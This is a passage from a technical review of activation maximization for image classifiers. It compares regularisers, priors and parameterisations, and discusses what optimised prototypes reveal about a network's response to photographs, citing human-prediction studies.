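With the standard choice, β = 1, a rise of 10 levels along a row adds 10 to the penalty whether it happens in one step or in ten steps of 1. With β = 2, the single step adds 100 and the ten small steps add 10 in total, so the penalty is much larger for sharp changes than for gradual ones.

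Mahendran and Vedaldi tested both exponents on inversion, a related task in which a program reconstructs a photograph from a network's activations. With β = 1, the reconstructions contained isolated spikes, because the penalty for a sharp change depends on the length of its outline and a very small spike adds little. Exponents of 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but blurred the image, and the researchers chose 2. Exponents below 1 better match the differences between neighbouring pixels in real photographs, but they make the spikes worse. As with the 1/f² prior, describing photographs more accurately does not guarantee a more natural-looking optimum.

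They also scale the penalties and the target so that each is around 1 for a reasonable image. For activation maximization, they divide the target by its highest value on the ImageNet validation photographs. The same settings then work for several networks, whereas a λ tuned for one network's scores may be far too strong or too weak for another's.

### Blur and clipping

A program can alter the image directly after each gradient step instead of subtracting a penalty. Yosinski and colleagues used a Gaussian blur, which weakens waves of high spatial frequency more than waves of low frequency. In a 224-pixel image, a blur with a standard deviation of one pixel removes 0.04% of a wave with one cycle, 33% of a wave with 32 cycles and over 99% of a wave with 112. *Feature Visualization* points out that blurring is equivalent to an L2 penalty with a different strength for each frequency. Like the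 1/f² prior, blurring does not restrain average brightness.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively explain why ordinary gradients need this correction. On ImageNet photographs, the five lowest-frequency edge filters in the first layer had an average activation of 90, while the five highest-frequency filters averaged 5.4. To use both kinds of information, the next layer may need larger weights on the weaker, high-frequency filters. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, which would strengthen its fine detail.

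Blurring weakens genuine edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of a similar colour, preserves edges better, but *Feature Visualization* calls the improvement slight.

Neither blur nor L2 decay makes a region perfectly flat. To show only the main object, Yosinski and colleagues therefore set the pixels with the smallest norms, or those that contribute least to the target, to exactly zero. They estimate a pixel's contribution as

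| Σ_colours x · ∂S/∂x |

This approximates how much the score would change if the pixel were set to zero. Computing the exact change would require a separate run of the network for every pixel.

At a converged L2 prototype, the derivative equals 2λx, so a pixel's estimated contribution is 2λ times its squared norm. Both rules therefore rank the pixels in the same order and remove the same ones. The rankings can differ only when something else, such as blur, has also shaped the image. Under either rule, the user decides in advance what share of the pixels to blank, so the size of the empty background carries no information about the classifier.

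### Random transformations

Another assumption is that real evidence for a class survives a small shift or rotation. With jitter, the program randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each gradient step, so the search maximises the average score over many shifted copies.

Jitter works well against checkerboards. In the strided example from Herdt and colleagues, every 2 × 2 block had the gradients 1, 1, 1 and −1. Random shifts of zero or one pixel in each direction put every pixel in all four positions equally often, so the average gradient is 0.5 everywhere and the checkerboard disappears.

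For a linear classifier, jitter blurs the weights because each weight belongs to a fixed position. A convolutional network slides its filters over the image, so a detector for eyes can still respond when an eye moves, and the gradient moves with the eye. This may be why Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures in AlexNet's "tree frog" prototype. They limit the shift to less than a quarter of the distance between neighbouring positions in the layer they visualise, which for AlexNet's class scores means at most 7 pixels.

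*Feature Visualization* uses a longer sequence of transformations at each of its 2,560 steps. The program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding.

Transformations can also remove patterns that the network does respond to. If a fine texture raises the score only at one exact alignment, averaging over shifts cancels its effect, even though the texture would still raise the score of an unshifted image. So a clean prototype from such a search doesn't show that the classifier is insensitive to noise.

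### Changing the search path

Penalties and transformations change which image is best. Preconditioning changes only how the search moves towards it. The program writes the image as x = Az, where z lists the strengths of waves and A scales the waves and adds them up. It then takes gradient steps in z. If F is the whole objective, including any penalty on x, the image changes by

x(t+1) = x(t) + η · AAᵀ · ∇F(x(t))

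If AAᵀ is invertible, this step is zero only where ∇F is zero, so a finished prototype satisfies the same balance condition as in an ordinary search.

Fine waves can take much longer than coarse ones to reach the balance between score and penalty. Take a linear score with an L2 penalty, and suppose that an ordinary step closes 1% of the remaining gap to the optimum. If the preconditioner slows each wave in proportion to 1/f², where f is its number of cycles, then after 500 steps a wave with one cycle has reached 99% of its final strength and a wave with 32 cycles only 0.5%, so the picture looks smooth. After 500,000 steps, the finer wave has also reached 99%, and the result is nearly the same L2 prototype that an ordinary search would find.

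A small change in the code, penalizing the wave coefficients with λ||z||² instead of the pixels with λ||x||², changes the objective. The linear prototype then becomes AAᵀw/(2λ), which stays smooth however long the search runs. Anyone reporting an "L2 penalty" on an image made of waves therefore needs to say whether it applies to the pixels or to the wave coefficients, and how the program scales the waves.

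The optimiser also affects the balance of frequencies. *Feature Visualization* scales the waves to have equal energy in typical images and uses Adam. For a linear score, Adam changes every entry of z by about the same amount per step, so a wave with a scale of 1/f gets an amplitude proportional to 1/f, whatever the size of its gradient. The frequency balance then resembles that of a photograph because of these settings, and we can learn little about the classifier from it. The article also measures how strongly red, green and blue vary together in the training photographs and applies a similar correction to colours.

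Deep networks have many local maxima, so preconditioning may act as a regulariser by leading the search to a different one. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it does this or only speeds up the search. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it was just slow. But with all other regularisers turned off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

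The Sobolev gradient of Baust and colleagues comes from redefining the size of a change to the image. To the usual sum of squared changes, they add γ times the squared differences between the changes of neighbouring pixels, so an uneven change counts as larger than a smooth one. The direction of steepest ascent under this measure is

(I − γΔ)⁻¹ ∇S

where I leaves the image as it is and Δ, the Laplacian, compares each pixel with its neighbours. In practice the program convolves the gradient with a fixed filter. This filter preserves more fine detail than a Gaussian does. With γ = 0.5 and a Gaussian of one pixel's width, the two treat broad waves almost identically, but at 112 cycles across a 224-pixel image the Sobolev filter keeps about 17% of a wave and the Gaussian 0.7%.

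Baust and colleagues also compare filtering only the gradient with filtering the whole image after each step. A gradient filter smooths each update once, while an image filter smooths it again at every later step. Filtering the image therefore changes the objective and is equivalent to adding a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. In "king crab" prototypes from the VGG19 classifier, filtering the gradient produced only fine detail, but filtering the image produced both coarse and fine structures, including people holding the crab, as in some training photographs. A grey L2 prototype could easily miss this kind of background cue.

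Their only measurements concern inversion. They reconstructed 1,000 photographs from one network's activations and had a second network classify the results. Total variation worked best for VGG19, with 44.0% of reconstructions classified correctly, compared with 43.5% when they Sobolev-filtered the gradient and 13.8% when they filtered both gradient and image. For the newer DenseNet121, filtering both worked best, at 10.4%, compared with 5.9% for total variation and 4.5% for filtering the gradient alone.

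### A fixed spectrum

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the Fourier method of *Feature Visualization* breaks down on newer networks. On average, prototypes from a vision transformer, a network that compares patches of the image instead of sliding filters over it, had far more high-frequency energy than photographs, a problem that did not occur with older networks such as VGG.

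Their method, MACO, does not let the search change the spectrum. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average r over natural images, such as those in ImageNet, and searches only for the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Fel and colleagues justify the choice with psychological experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

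MACO fixes the strength of every wave in the image separately, so by Parseval's theorem every image it can produce has the same norm. An L2 penalty would therefore subtract the same amount from every image's score and have no effect. In 2009, Erhan and co-authors also fixed the norm, but only for the image as a whole. Fixing each wave's strength rules out a mostly grey prototype. It also means that the image must contain a photograph's usual amount of broad tone and fine texture, even if the class score depends on neither.

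The surplus has to appear somewhere in the image, often as background that doesn't matter to the class. Fel and colleagues therefore average the input gradients over the whole search and use the result as a transparency mask, which fades out areas where the gradients were small. The mask makes the background blank again in the displayed image but doesn't change the underlying one.

A fixed spectrum also excludes some accurate pictures. A honeycomb that fills the frame concentrates its power at a few frequencies, so MACO cannot draw one. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that images may need to depart from the natural spectrum to show what a model has learned, including its reliance on coincidental features.

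The MACO paper compared its method with the Fourier method and with a search over raw pixels, making prototypes for 500 ImageNet classes. MACO used two random transformations, which were adding noise and cropping to about a quarter of the image, while the other methods used ten. The plausibility score is the distance between a prototype's internal activations and those of real photographs of the class. The transferability test checked whether six other classifiers recognised the class from the prototype.

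| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| | Raw pixels | 1,866 | 1,920 | 1,933 |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| | Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| | Raw pixels | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |
| Transferability, range over six classifiers | MACO | 64–96% | 48–84% | 82–97% |
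| | Fourier | 25–61% | 25–62% | 20–64% |

MACO was best on every measure, but its Fréchet Inception Distance was only 2% to 8% lower than that of the Fourier method. The large gains were in plausibility and transferability.

A separate experiment on FlexiViT, with different absolute figures, shows how much the result depends on the crops and noise. Without them, MACO's Fréchet Inception Distance rose from 208.1 to 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without its transformations, so the fixed spectrum alone did not make the images more realistic by this measure. Removing the crops and noise also raised the class score from 5.05 to 11.7, which means the more realistic images were much further from maximising the score.

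### Learned priors

An image with a natural spectrum can still show a bird with two heads. Preventing such errors requires a model trained on images, and Montavon and colleagues describe two ways to use one.

The first adds the model's log-density to the log-probability of the class. Their example is a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network whose log-density is

log p(x) = Σ_j log(1 + exp(w_j·x + b_j)) − ½ xᵀC⁻¹x + constant

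Each w_j is a pattern learned from training images, b_j is a constant, and C is a covariance matrix. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero shows how the model affects the prototype:

x* = C(∇log P_c(x*) + Σ_j s_j w_j)

The number s_j lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the image matches pattern j more closely. The model's own patterns therefore contribute to the image along with the classifier's gradient, whereas with an L2 penalty only the gradient contributes.

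The second way uses a generator g, a network that turns a short list of numbers, the code z, into an image. One common kind is the generative adversarial network, in which the generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Nguyen and co-authors introduced this approach to activation maximization in 2016. As Montavon and colleagues write it, the program searches for the code that maximises

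log P_c(g(z)) − λ||z||²

The L2 penalty remains, but it now pulls the generator's input code, rather than the pixels, toward zero. If λ is very large, the search returns g(0), which is an image from the generator instead of a blank grey. The classifier's gradient also reaches the code only through the generator, so a pixel change that the generator cannot produce never appears in the prototype. Montavon and colleagues caution that a probable code does not always give a probable image.

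One comparison, on a three-layer classifier of MNIST digits, tested a Boltzmann machine and a generator against an L2 penalty centred on the average training image of each digit. The generator had two layers, and its L2 penalty was centred on the digit's average code. The classifier recognised every prototype with full certainty, but only the Boltzmann machine and the generator gave sharp, realistic digits. So a classifier's certainty doesn't show whether a prototype looks natural. The comparison is limited to how prototypes look, on small images of simple shapes, and it leaves out the 2013 L2 penalty, which pulls towards a blank grey.

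Wei and co-authors used a simpler learned prior for photographs. According to *Feature Visualization*, their penalty measures how far each patch of the prototype is from the most similar patch in a database of training images. This gives the prototype natural colours without a model of whole objects.

### What a strong prior adds and hides

Three pixels are enough to show both effects. Suppose a linear classifier has the weights (1, 0, 5). In photographs, the first two pixels have a variance of 1 and almost always rise and fall together, with a covariance of 0.9. The third is independent and hardly varies, with a variance of 0.01. With λ = 0.5, the L2 prototype is (1, 0, 5). A Gaussian prior with the covariance of the photographs gives C∇S, which is

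(1, 0.9, 0.05)

The second pixel is now bright although it doesn't affect the score, and the third pixel, which has the largest weight, has almost vanished. Each value reasonably describes high-scoring photographs. But the prototype doesn't show that a small change to the third pixel can dominate the score, which a user checking the classifier would want to know.

The same correction removed the misleading dark pixel in the earlier two-pixel example, where the second weight only cancelled shared noise. A prior that includes the correlations between pixels is better than the L2 penalty for showing what accompanies a high score in real photographs, but worse for showing what the classifier computes.

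A generator can add whole objects. If a dog classifier uses only the texture of fur, a generator trained on photographs will still tend to draw a dog with a head and legs, so the classifier seems to respond to the whole animal. If the classifier also gives a high dog score to a certain pattern of noise, the picture won't reveal this flaw, because the generator can't draw the noise.

Montavon and colleagues recommend different priors for two uses. To check a classifier for flaws, a user should avoid a prior that fits its training images too closely, because the search then mostly maximises the prior. A slightly weak prior that only favours natural colours may be enough. To learn about a class that the classifier already predicts correctly, a weak prior is the greater danger, because the search may end far from any real example.

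Realism scores cannot show whether a prototype reflects what the classifier has learned. A prior that keeps images close to photographs will score well on similarity to photographs regardless, so Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of their comparison.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The older regularisers remain common, usually in combination. Flovik used an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations to visualise a feature that a ResNet-18 uses to recognise golf balls. The search started from noise, passed through circular shapes and ended with an image that clearly resembled golf balls. In 2026, Gustav and co-authors optimised waves instead of pixels, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* moved the search into the latent space of a diffusion model, the compressed form in which the model represents images.

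*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) changes the search path by building the image from many layers of different resolutions. The coarsest is a single pixel stretched over the whole picture, and the finest has 224 × 224 pixels. The program enlarges the layers to full size, adds them up and limits the result to the displayable range, and it optimises all the layers together. The single-pixel layer receives the sum of the derivatives from all 50,176 positions, and any change to it affects the whole picture. Broad changes of tone therefore happen much faster than in a search over separate pixels.

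They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and search for an image that matches a text description instead of one that raises a class score. Searching over raw pixels gave noise-like patterns. Random transformations and averaging over three CLIP models added some structure, and the layers of different resolution then gave coherent pictures. The power in a generated image fell with frequency at about the rate found in photographs. The method used no generative model, so realistic content need not always come from a learned prior.

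However, Fort and Whitaker's evidence is mainly example pictures, and extra text prompts affect how these look. They used some prompts to encourage high-quality rendering or a "cohesive single subject", and others to discourage writing and overlapping exposures. A picture with one clear object is therefore weak evidence that the layers themselves prevent repeated fragments. The finest layer can produce any image on its own, including noise, so the result may also depend on stopping after 100 steps. Fort and Whitaker say that they lack a complete theory of why the method works and that some CLIP models gave poor images for no obvious reason.

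*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the prototype's activations inside the network to those of real photographs instead of maximising the score. For a class, the photographs are a random selection of its images. In each channel, the method sorts the activations by size and penalises the squared differences between values of the same rank. Suppose a channel responds to beaks, and its sorted activations in a typical photograph are 9, 1, 0 and 0. A prototype with three beaks might give 9, 9, 9 and 0, for an average squared difference of about 36. The method therefore discourages repeated parts directly. It still adds total-variation and L2 penalties to reduce noise.

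Sorting discards the positions of the activations, which may be why VITAL, like the methods it was compared with, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements. The photographs may also activate features that have no influence on the class score, and the prototype will include those features. When visualising neurons inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the neuron. A beak detector, for example, should not produce a picture of the grass that often surrounds birds.

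A separate CLIP model classified each picture as a test of recognisability. For ResNet50, its accuracy was 66.6% on VITAL's images, 12.9% on MACO's and 6.7% on those made with the Fourier method, compared with 69.1% on real photographs. It was 29.9% for DeepInversion, an older method that maximises the class score while matching feature statistics. For a large vision transformer, ViT-L-32, accuracy was 56.0% on VITAL's images and 17.5% on MACO's. DeepInversion had a better Fréchet Inception Distance than VITAL on ResNet50, 35.8 against 58.8, while MACO's was 360.7. Methods that copy the statistics of real photographs score better on these measures, so the scores are better evidence that the pictures are recognisable than that they are faithful.

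The results for MACO also differ between the two papers. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50 itself assigned only 29.4% of MACO's images to the intended class. Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of the images made for a ResNetV2. The papers used different networks and image sizes, 224 pixels in the newer tests and 512 in the older ones. MACO's performance evidently depends a good deal on the setup.

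### Choosing a regulariser

The choice of regulariser depends on whether the picture is meant to show what the classifier computes or a recognisable form of the class. Running both a weak and a strong regulariser on the same class often helps. If a body part appears only with the strong one, its prior may have supplied that part.

| Purpose | Suitable regulariser | What to allow for |
|---|---|---|
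| See which pixels the score is most sensitive to | L2 penalty on the pixels | Grey background, and fine patterns caused by the architecture |
| Look for flaws or reliance on background | Total variation or light blur, with and without jitter | Objects may be hard to recognise, and jitter can hide sensitivity to noise |
| Get a recognisable image from an older network such as VGG | Fourier parameterisation with random shifts, scaling and rotation | Repeated parts, and a frequency balance that comes partly from the settings |
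| Visualise a large modern network without using photographs of the class | MACO | Irrelevant background, and no patterns that need an unusual spectrum |
| Show what typically activates a class or neuron, with photographs available | VITAL | Features from the photographs that the score may not use |
| Illustrate a class that the classifier is known to predict correctly | Generator or learned density | Objects that the prior completes, and flaws that it hides |

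## Judging what a prototype shows about the classifier

An L2 prototype shows how strongly a class score responds to each pixel of one unusual image. It doesn't show how the classifier treats photographs, which is what people who make prototypes usually want to know. A few edges on a grey background therefore don't establish that the network ignores background and colour, that it recognises objects by edges alone, that only the marked places affect the score, that the network can't detect overall shape, or that the picture is a typical member of the class.

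Marks are better evidence than grey areas, because a mark shows that changing those pixels raises the score, at least in that image. Grey shows only that the derivative is small there, and the score may still respond to the same area in other images.

### Background and colour

The penalty can make a prototype's background look grey even when the classifier uses it, because many weakly weighted pixels become too faint to see. A grey background can therefore wrongly suggest that the classifier relies only on the object. Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 1 to each of 100 pixels on a bird's wing and a weight of 0.01 to each of 40,000 pixels around the bird. If the wing pixels in the prototype end 100 levels from the mean colour, the background pixels end 1 level from it and look grey.

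In a photograph where all these pixels are 40 levels above the mean, the wing adds 100 × 1 × 40 = 4,000 to the score and the background adds 40,000 × 0.01 × 40 = 16,000. The background contributes four times as much as the wing, although it is almost invisible in the prototype.

A network may really ignore the background. A user can test this by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from other photographs, some of the same class and some of different classes. If accuracy falls more with backgrounds from different classes, the background matters. The same-class backgrounds are needed for comparison because cutting and pasting leaves traces around the outline, which can themselves lower accuracy. Filling the background with plain grey is a weaker test, since such images are very rare in the training data and the network may fail on them for that reason alone.

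To test how much the classifier relies on colour, the user can convert photographs to greyscale, rotate their hues or tint them, and measure how accuracy changes. Jiang and colleagues instead used generated images. Their samples for three classes of small photographs varied in overall colour temperature, and they took this to reflect the network's invariance to it. But they had also used a second network to make the samples look realistic, so some of the variation may have come from that network. Measuring accuracy on tinted test photographs would show whether the classifier is invariant to colour temperature.

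Other search methods can produce colours that an L2 prototype leaves grey. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) also used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes random changes to images and keeps those with the highest probability for a class. One of its images for "starfish" contained the animal's orange and the blue of water. The blue may have been an accident of the search, but it is a good reason to test the classifier on starfish against other backgrounds.

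### Edges and marked places

The L2 penalty does not favour edges, so the edges in a prototype come from the network's gradient. Some of them come from strides, pooling or weights that cancel shared noise, and these don't show that the network needs edges to classify a photograph. The network may still depend heavily on edges, but "edges" can mean the outline of an object or the fine markings on its surface.

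Filtering photographs tests which spatial frequencies the classifier needs. If the classifier still recognises photographs after a strong blur, it can't be relying on sharp edges alone. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, since a network trained on sharp photographs may fail on blurred ones only because they are unfamiliar.

Cue-conflict images separate outline from surface by combining the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a teapot covered in strawberry skin. The user counts how often the classifier chooses the shape's class and how often it chooses the texture's class over many such images. The classifier should first be able to recognise the silhouette and the patch of texture when each is shown alone. Otherwise, a preference for texture may only mean that the silhouettes were too crude.

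The positions of the marks are also easy to over-interpret. The penalty is the same everywhere in the image, and the initial noise can determine where a mark appears. In photographs, the object may be somewhere else. To test whether a part matters, a user can cover it in photographs and compare the effect with that of covering an equally large area elsewhere.

Pasting tests whether a mark also raises the score outside the prototype. Because the prototype consists of departures from the mean image, the user can add a mark's pixel values directly to a photograph, in several positions. Two comparisons make the result more informative:

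- A mark of the same norm from another class's prototype shows whether any strong pattern would have the same effect.
- A cut-out from a real photograph shows whether the viewer has identified the mark correctly. If a mark that looks like a beak raises the score but real beaks do not, the network is probably responding to some fine pattern in the mark.

Another option is to train a probe, a linear classifier that is trained to detect beaks from the network's internal activations. However, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke show in *Probing the Probes* (2025) that an accurate probe may not have learned the intended concept. They trained ordinary probes for 148 concepts, such as "horse", on the activations of a ResNet50. They then trained a second set using only images without the concept, with the images the first probes had wrongly flagged as the positive examples. The ordinary probes were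 right 81% of the time and the second set 74%, where guessing would give 50%. An accurate "beak" probe may therefore have learned to detect feathers or sky.

### Overall shape

Prototypes often contain scattered or repeated parts, which suggests that the class score doesn't depend on how the parts fit together. The L2 penalty neither favors a coherent arrangement nor forces fragments, and prototypes from robust networks can show whole objects under a similar L2 limit.

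Many of the images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved repeat one pattern. When they removed some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell, but only slightly. They concluded that networks tend to learn low- and middle-level features rather than the global structure of objects.

The experiment shows that extra copies can raise a network's confidence, but arrangement may still matter in photographs. A score could rise with the number of fox ears in an image and also be higher when the ears are on a head.

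A more direct test is to cut photographs into square tiles and shuffle them. The tile borders add edges, so the shuffled photographs should be compared with unshuffled ones that have the same borders. If shuffling makes little difference to the classifier's output, the classifier depends little on how parts larger than a tile are arranged. Repeating the test with several tile sizes shows the scale at which arrangement begins to matter.

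### Typical members of the class

The word "prototype" suggests a typical example, and researchers sometimes define it that way. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) lists "What is a typical example of this specific class" among the questions one can answer with activation maximization, and calls such an example a "prototype".

An L2 prototype does not show a typical image of its class, whatever the network has learned. The search maximizes the class score instead of averaging images of the class, and the penalty makes blank grey the most probable image. A bird prototype is therefore mostly grey with a few edges, unlike almost all photographs of birds.

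The marked feature may still occur in most photographs of the class, which is a weaker claim. To check this, a user can start with the photographs that have the highest class scores, but these are extremes, as the prototype is. The user should also look at photographs with middling and low scores, and count how many contain the feature.

Even optimised images that look much better than L2 prototypes can be far from typical. Görgün and colleagues made class images with the Fourier method, and ResNet50 assigned only 21.3% of them to the intended class. They also plotted photographs and Fourier images of five dog breeds on a two-dimensional map of the network's activations just before the class scores. The photographs formed five clusters, one per breed, while the Fourier images for all five breeds fell on a single point away from every photograph. Such maps can distort distances, but the low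 classification accuracy also suggests that the network responds to these images very differently from photographs.

### Confident predictions for unrecognisable images

A high class probability is little evidence of what an image looks like, although it is sometimes offered as evidence that a prototype captures the class. Nguyen and colleagues showed this with evolved images and with gradient-ascent images made without a penalty. The gradient-ascent images reached 99.99% but were mostly unrecognisable.

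One version of the evolutionary search changed individual pixels at random. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over all 1,000 ImageNet classes was 21.59%, but for 45 classes the search found images that looked like television static and received at least 99% confidence. A second version built images from regular patterns, with symmetry and repetition, and reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Correctly classified ImageNet photographs had a median of 86.7%, so confidence alone could not distinguish the patterned images from photographs.

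Nguyen et al. explain this by how classifiers divide the space of images. A classifier only has to separate the classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that contains photographs of that class. An image deep inside the region can get a confident prediction without resembling any of those photographs.

Many of the fooling images contain something recognisable once the viewer knows the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" or a grid of buttons for "remote control". This suggests that a single distinctive feature can be enough for a confident prediction. Knowing the class also makes these features much easier to recognise, so a fair test of whether a prototype is recognisable is to have people name it without being told the class.

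Some of these patterns are specific to one network. When Nguyen and his co-authors trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights, images evolved for one got the same top prediction from the other 64.4% of the time. The figure was about 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures. Running a prototype through a second classifier is an easy way to check whether it shows something that classifiers tend to learn from the data or a peculiarity of one network.

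### Activations inside the network

Most of the direct evidence on whether optimised images explain a network's response to photographs comes from studies of images made with later regularisers, not with the L2 penalty alone. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues compared what happens inside Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) when it processes photographs and when it processes class images made by the method of *Feature Visualization*.

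For each layer, one study measured whether a class's prototype and photographs of the same class activated the same units most strongly. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the units from most to least strongly activated, and rescaled the result so that 1 is the usual similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

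Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the rescaled similarity was close to zero. In many of these layers, photographs of crocodiles were no more similar to the optimised crocodile image than to photographs of flowers or pizza. Similarity rose in the last third, as expected, because the search had maximised the class score. Geirhos and his co-authors conclude that the network processes the two kinds of image along largely different paths, which casts doubt on using optimised images to explain how it processes photographs.

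An L2 prototype might score even lower on this measure, because its blank background would not activate many of the units that respond to the backgrounds of photographs. That would lower the correlation even if the marks showed exactly the features the classifier uses. Low similarity is therefore a reason to test a mark in photographs, not proof that the mark is misleading.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that 156 hidden channels in a ResNet-50 stayed at zero for every image in the ImageNet training set, yet activation maximization produced ordinary-looking pictures for them. A picture of a hidden channel is therefore not evidence that the network uses that channel. They also show that someone can deliberately alter a network to make its optimised images misleading while hardly changing its accuracy.

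Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, reply that unnatural activations come from particular methods, not from optimised images in general. They optimise pixels directly, penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels, and apply strong random scaling, rotation and shifts. For 11 ImageNet classes, they compare each prototype's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of its class, again using Spearman's correlation.

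| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of a different class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For three example classes in ResNet-18, images made with the method from *Feature Visualization* scored between 0.22 and 0.33, lower than photographs of the wrong class. The choice of regulariser strongly affects this measure.

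The prototypes' lead over real photographs is less impressive than it looks. An average over 100 photographs loses what is peculiar to each one, so an image with only their common features can come closer to the average than any real photograph. Tagade and Rumbelow also chose their transformations by trying 125 combinations on the class "goldfish" and keeping the one with the highest Spearman similarity. Goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, but they still tuned the method to the measure they later used to judge it.

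They also report L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between activations, because it accounts for their size, whereas Spearman's correlation uses only their order. In 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of Inception-V1, the prototypes were closer to the class average by this measure than individual photographs were. This supports their main point that an optimised image can have fairly natural activations. Neither measure shows whether the shared activations are the ones that determine the class score.

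### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what a function's extremes can show about its other values, even when the search finds those extremes perfectly. Suppose a user has the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, and wants to predict the activation for another image. Guessing the midpoint of the two values is never wrong by more than half the difference between them. For neural networks in general, no way of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

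The problem remains even if the function is linear, as long as it has more than one input. Take two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and two possible scores:

0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2

0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2

Both formulas reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), but the image (1, 0) scores 0.9 with the first and 0.1 with the second.

Replacing the limits on pixel values with an L2 penalty helps in this case because the prototypes are then proportional to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so the user can tell which score is which. If the user also knows λ, they can work out the weights and predict how the score differs between any two images.

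Nonlinear scores don't have this advantage. At λ = 0.5, the scores x_1 and x_1 + max(0, 2x_2 − 4) have the same L2 prototype, (1, 0), and both equal 1 there. But the image (0, 10) scores 0 with the first and 16 with the second, so the prototype gives no information about the score where the ReLU is active.

These results concern what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and a real network may be more predictable. Geirhos and his co-authors report very preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand. In Inception-V1, people could interpret a unit better when its gradient changed direction less over the first two steps of a search, though the correlation was modest (−0.36).

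### What people can predict

Several experiments have measured whether optimised images help people predict a network's response to photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes two laboratory studies, with 10 and 23 participants. Participants saw reference images that activated a feature map in Inception-V1 very strongly or very weakly, and then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly.

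In the first study, participants were right 82% of the time with optimised reference images and 92% with photographs from the dataset. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they were right, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants, and feature maps chosen for being easy to interpret gave about the same results as randomly chosen ones.

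One condition in the second study used a single strongly activating reference image, which is closer to how people often use prototypes. Accuracy was about 65% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph. A single image of either kind seems to be much less informative than a set.

Photographs might have an unfair advantage here, since the new images were photographs too. Borowski and her co-authors reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how a network responds to natural images. Supporters of optimised images argue that these should isolate the feature that causes the activation, whereas in photographs a dog's eye usually comes with a dog's face.

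*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim with 323 online participants. The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a 90 × 90 pixel patch. Participants saw two versions with the patch in different places and had to choose the one that activated the unit more.

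Participants were right 68% of the time with optimised reference images, 66% to 67% with photographs and other alternatives, and 60% with none. A simple rule, always choosing the version that hid less of the main object, was right 63% of the time. Optimised images therefore helped somewhat in judging which places in a photograph mattered, but not measurably more than photographs did. This is a reason to be cautious about using the marks in a prototype to infer which places matter.

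A larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), tested whether the results depend on the network. It collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, using a task like that of Borowski and colleagues. Photographs helped participants more than optimised images in every network where the study compared the two. Optimised images from an adversarially robust ResNet-50 were more helpful than those from the ordinary version, but still less helpful than photographs.

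A follow-up test on two networks was slightly harder. Its new photographs came from activations around the 99th percentile, which are still unusually strong, rather than from the very extremes. With optimised reference images, accuracy fell close to chance. People who know what a unit responds to most strongly may therefore understand little about how it behaves on ordinary photographs.

More recent work has focused on making the images recognisable. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate class images against the class name, to compare images of hidden units with photographs, and to describe class images without knowing the class, so that a label could not help them. A language model then scored how similar each description was in meaning to the true class. The median score for VITAL, their own method, was more than 0.2 higher than the medians for the other methods tested. This shows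 that people can recognise the images, but not that they can predict what the network will do.

None of these studies tested grey L2 prototypes of classes. Most examined hidden units and used sets of images made with the Fourier method and random transformations. L2 prototypes are usually harder to recognise, so there is little reason to expect them to do better on these tasks. No experiment asked participants to use them as maps of a score's sensitivity.

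### What L2 prototypes are good for

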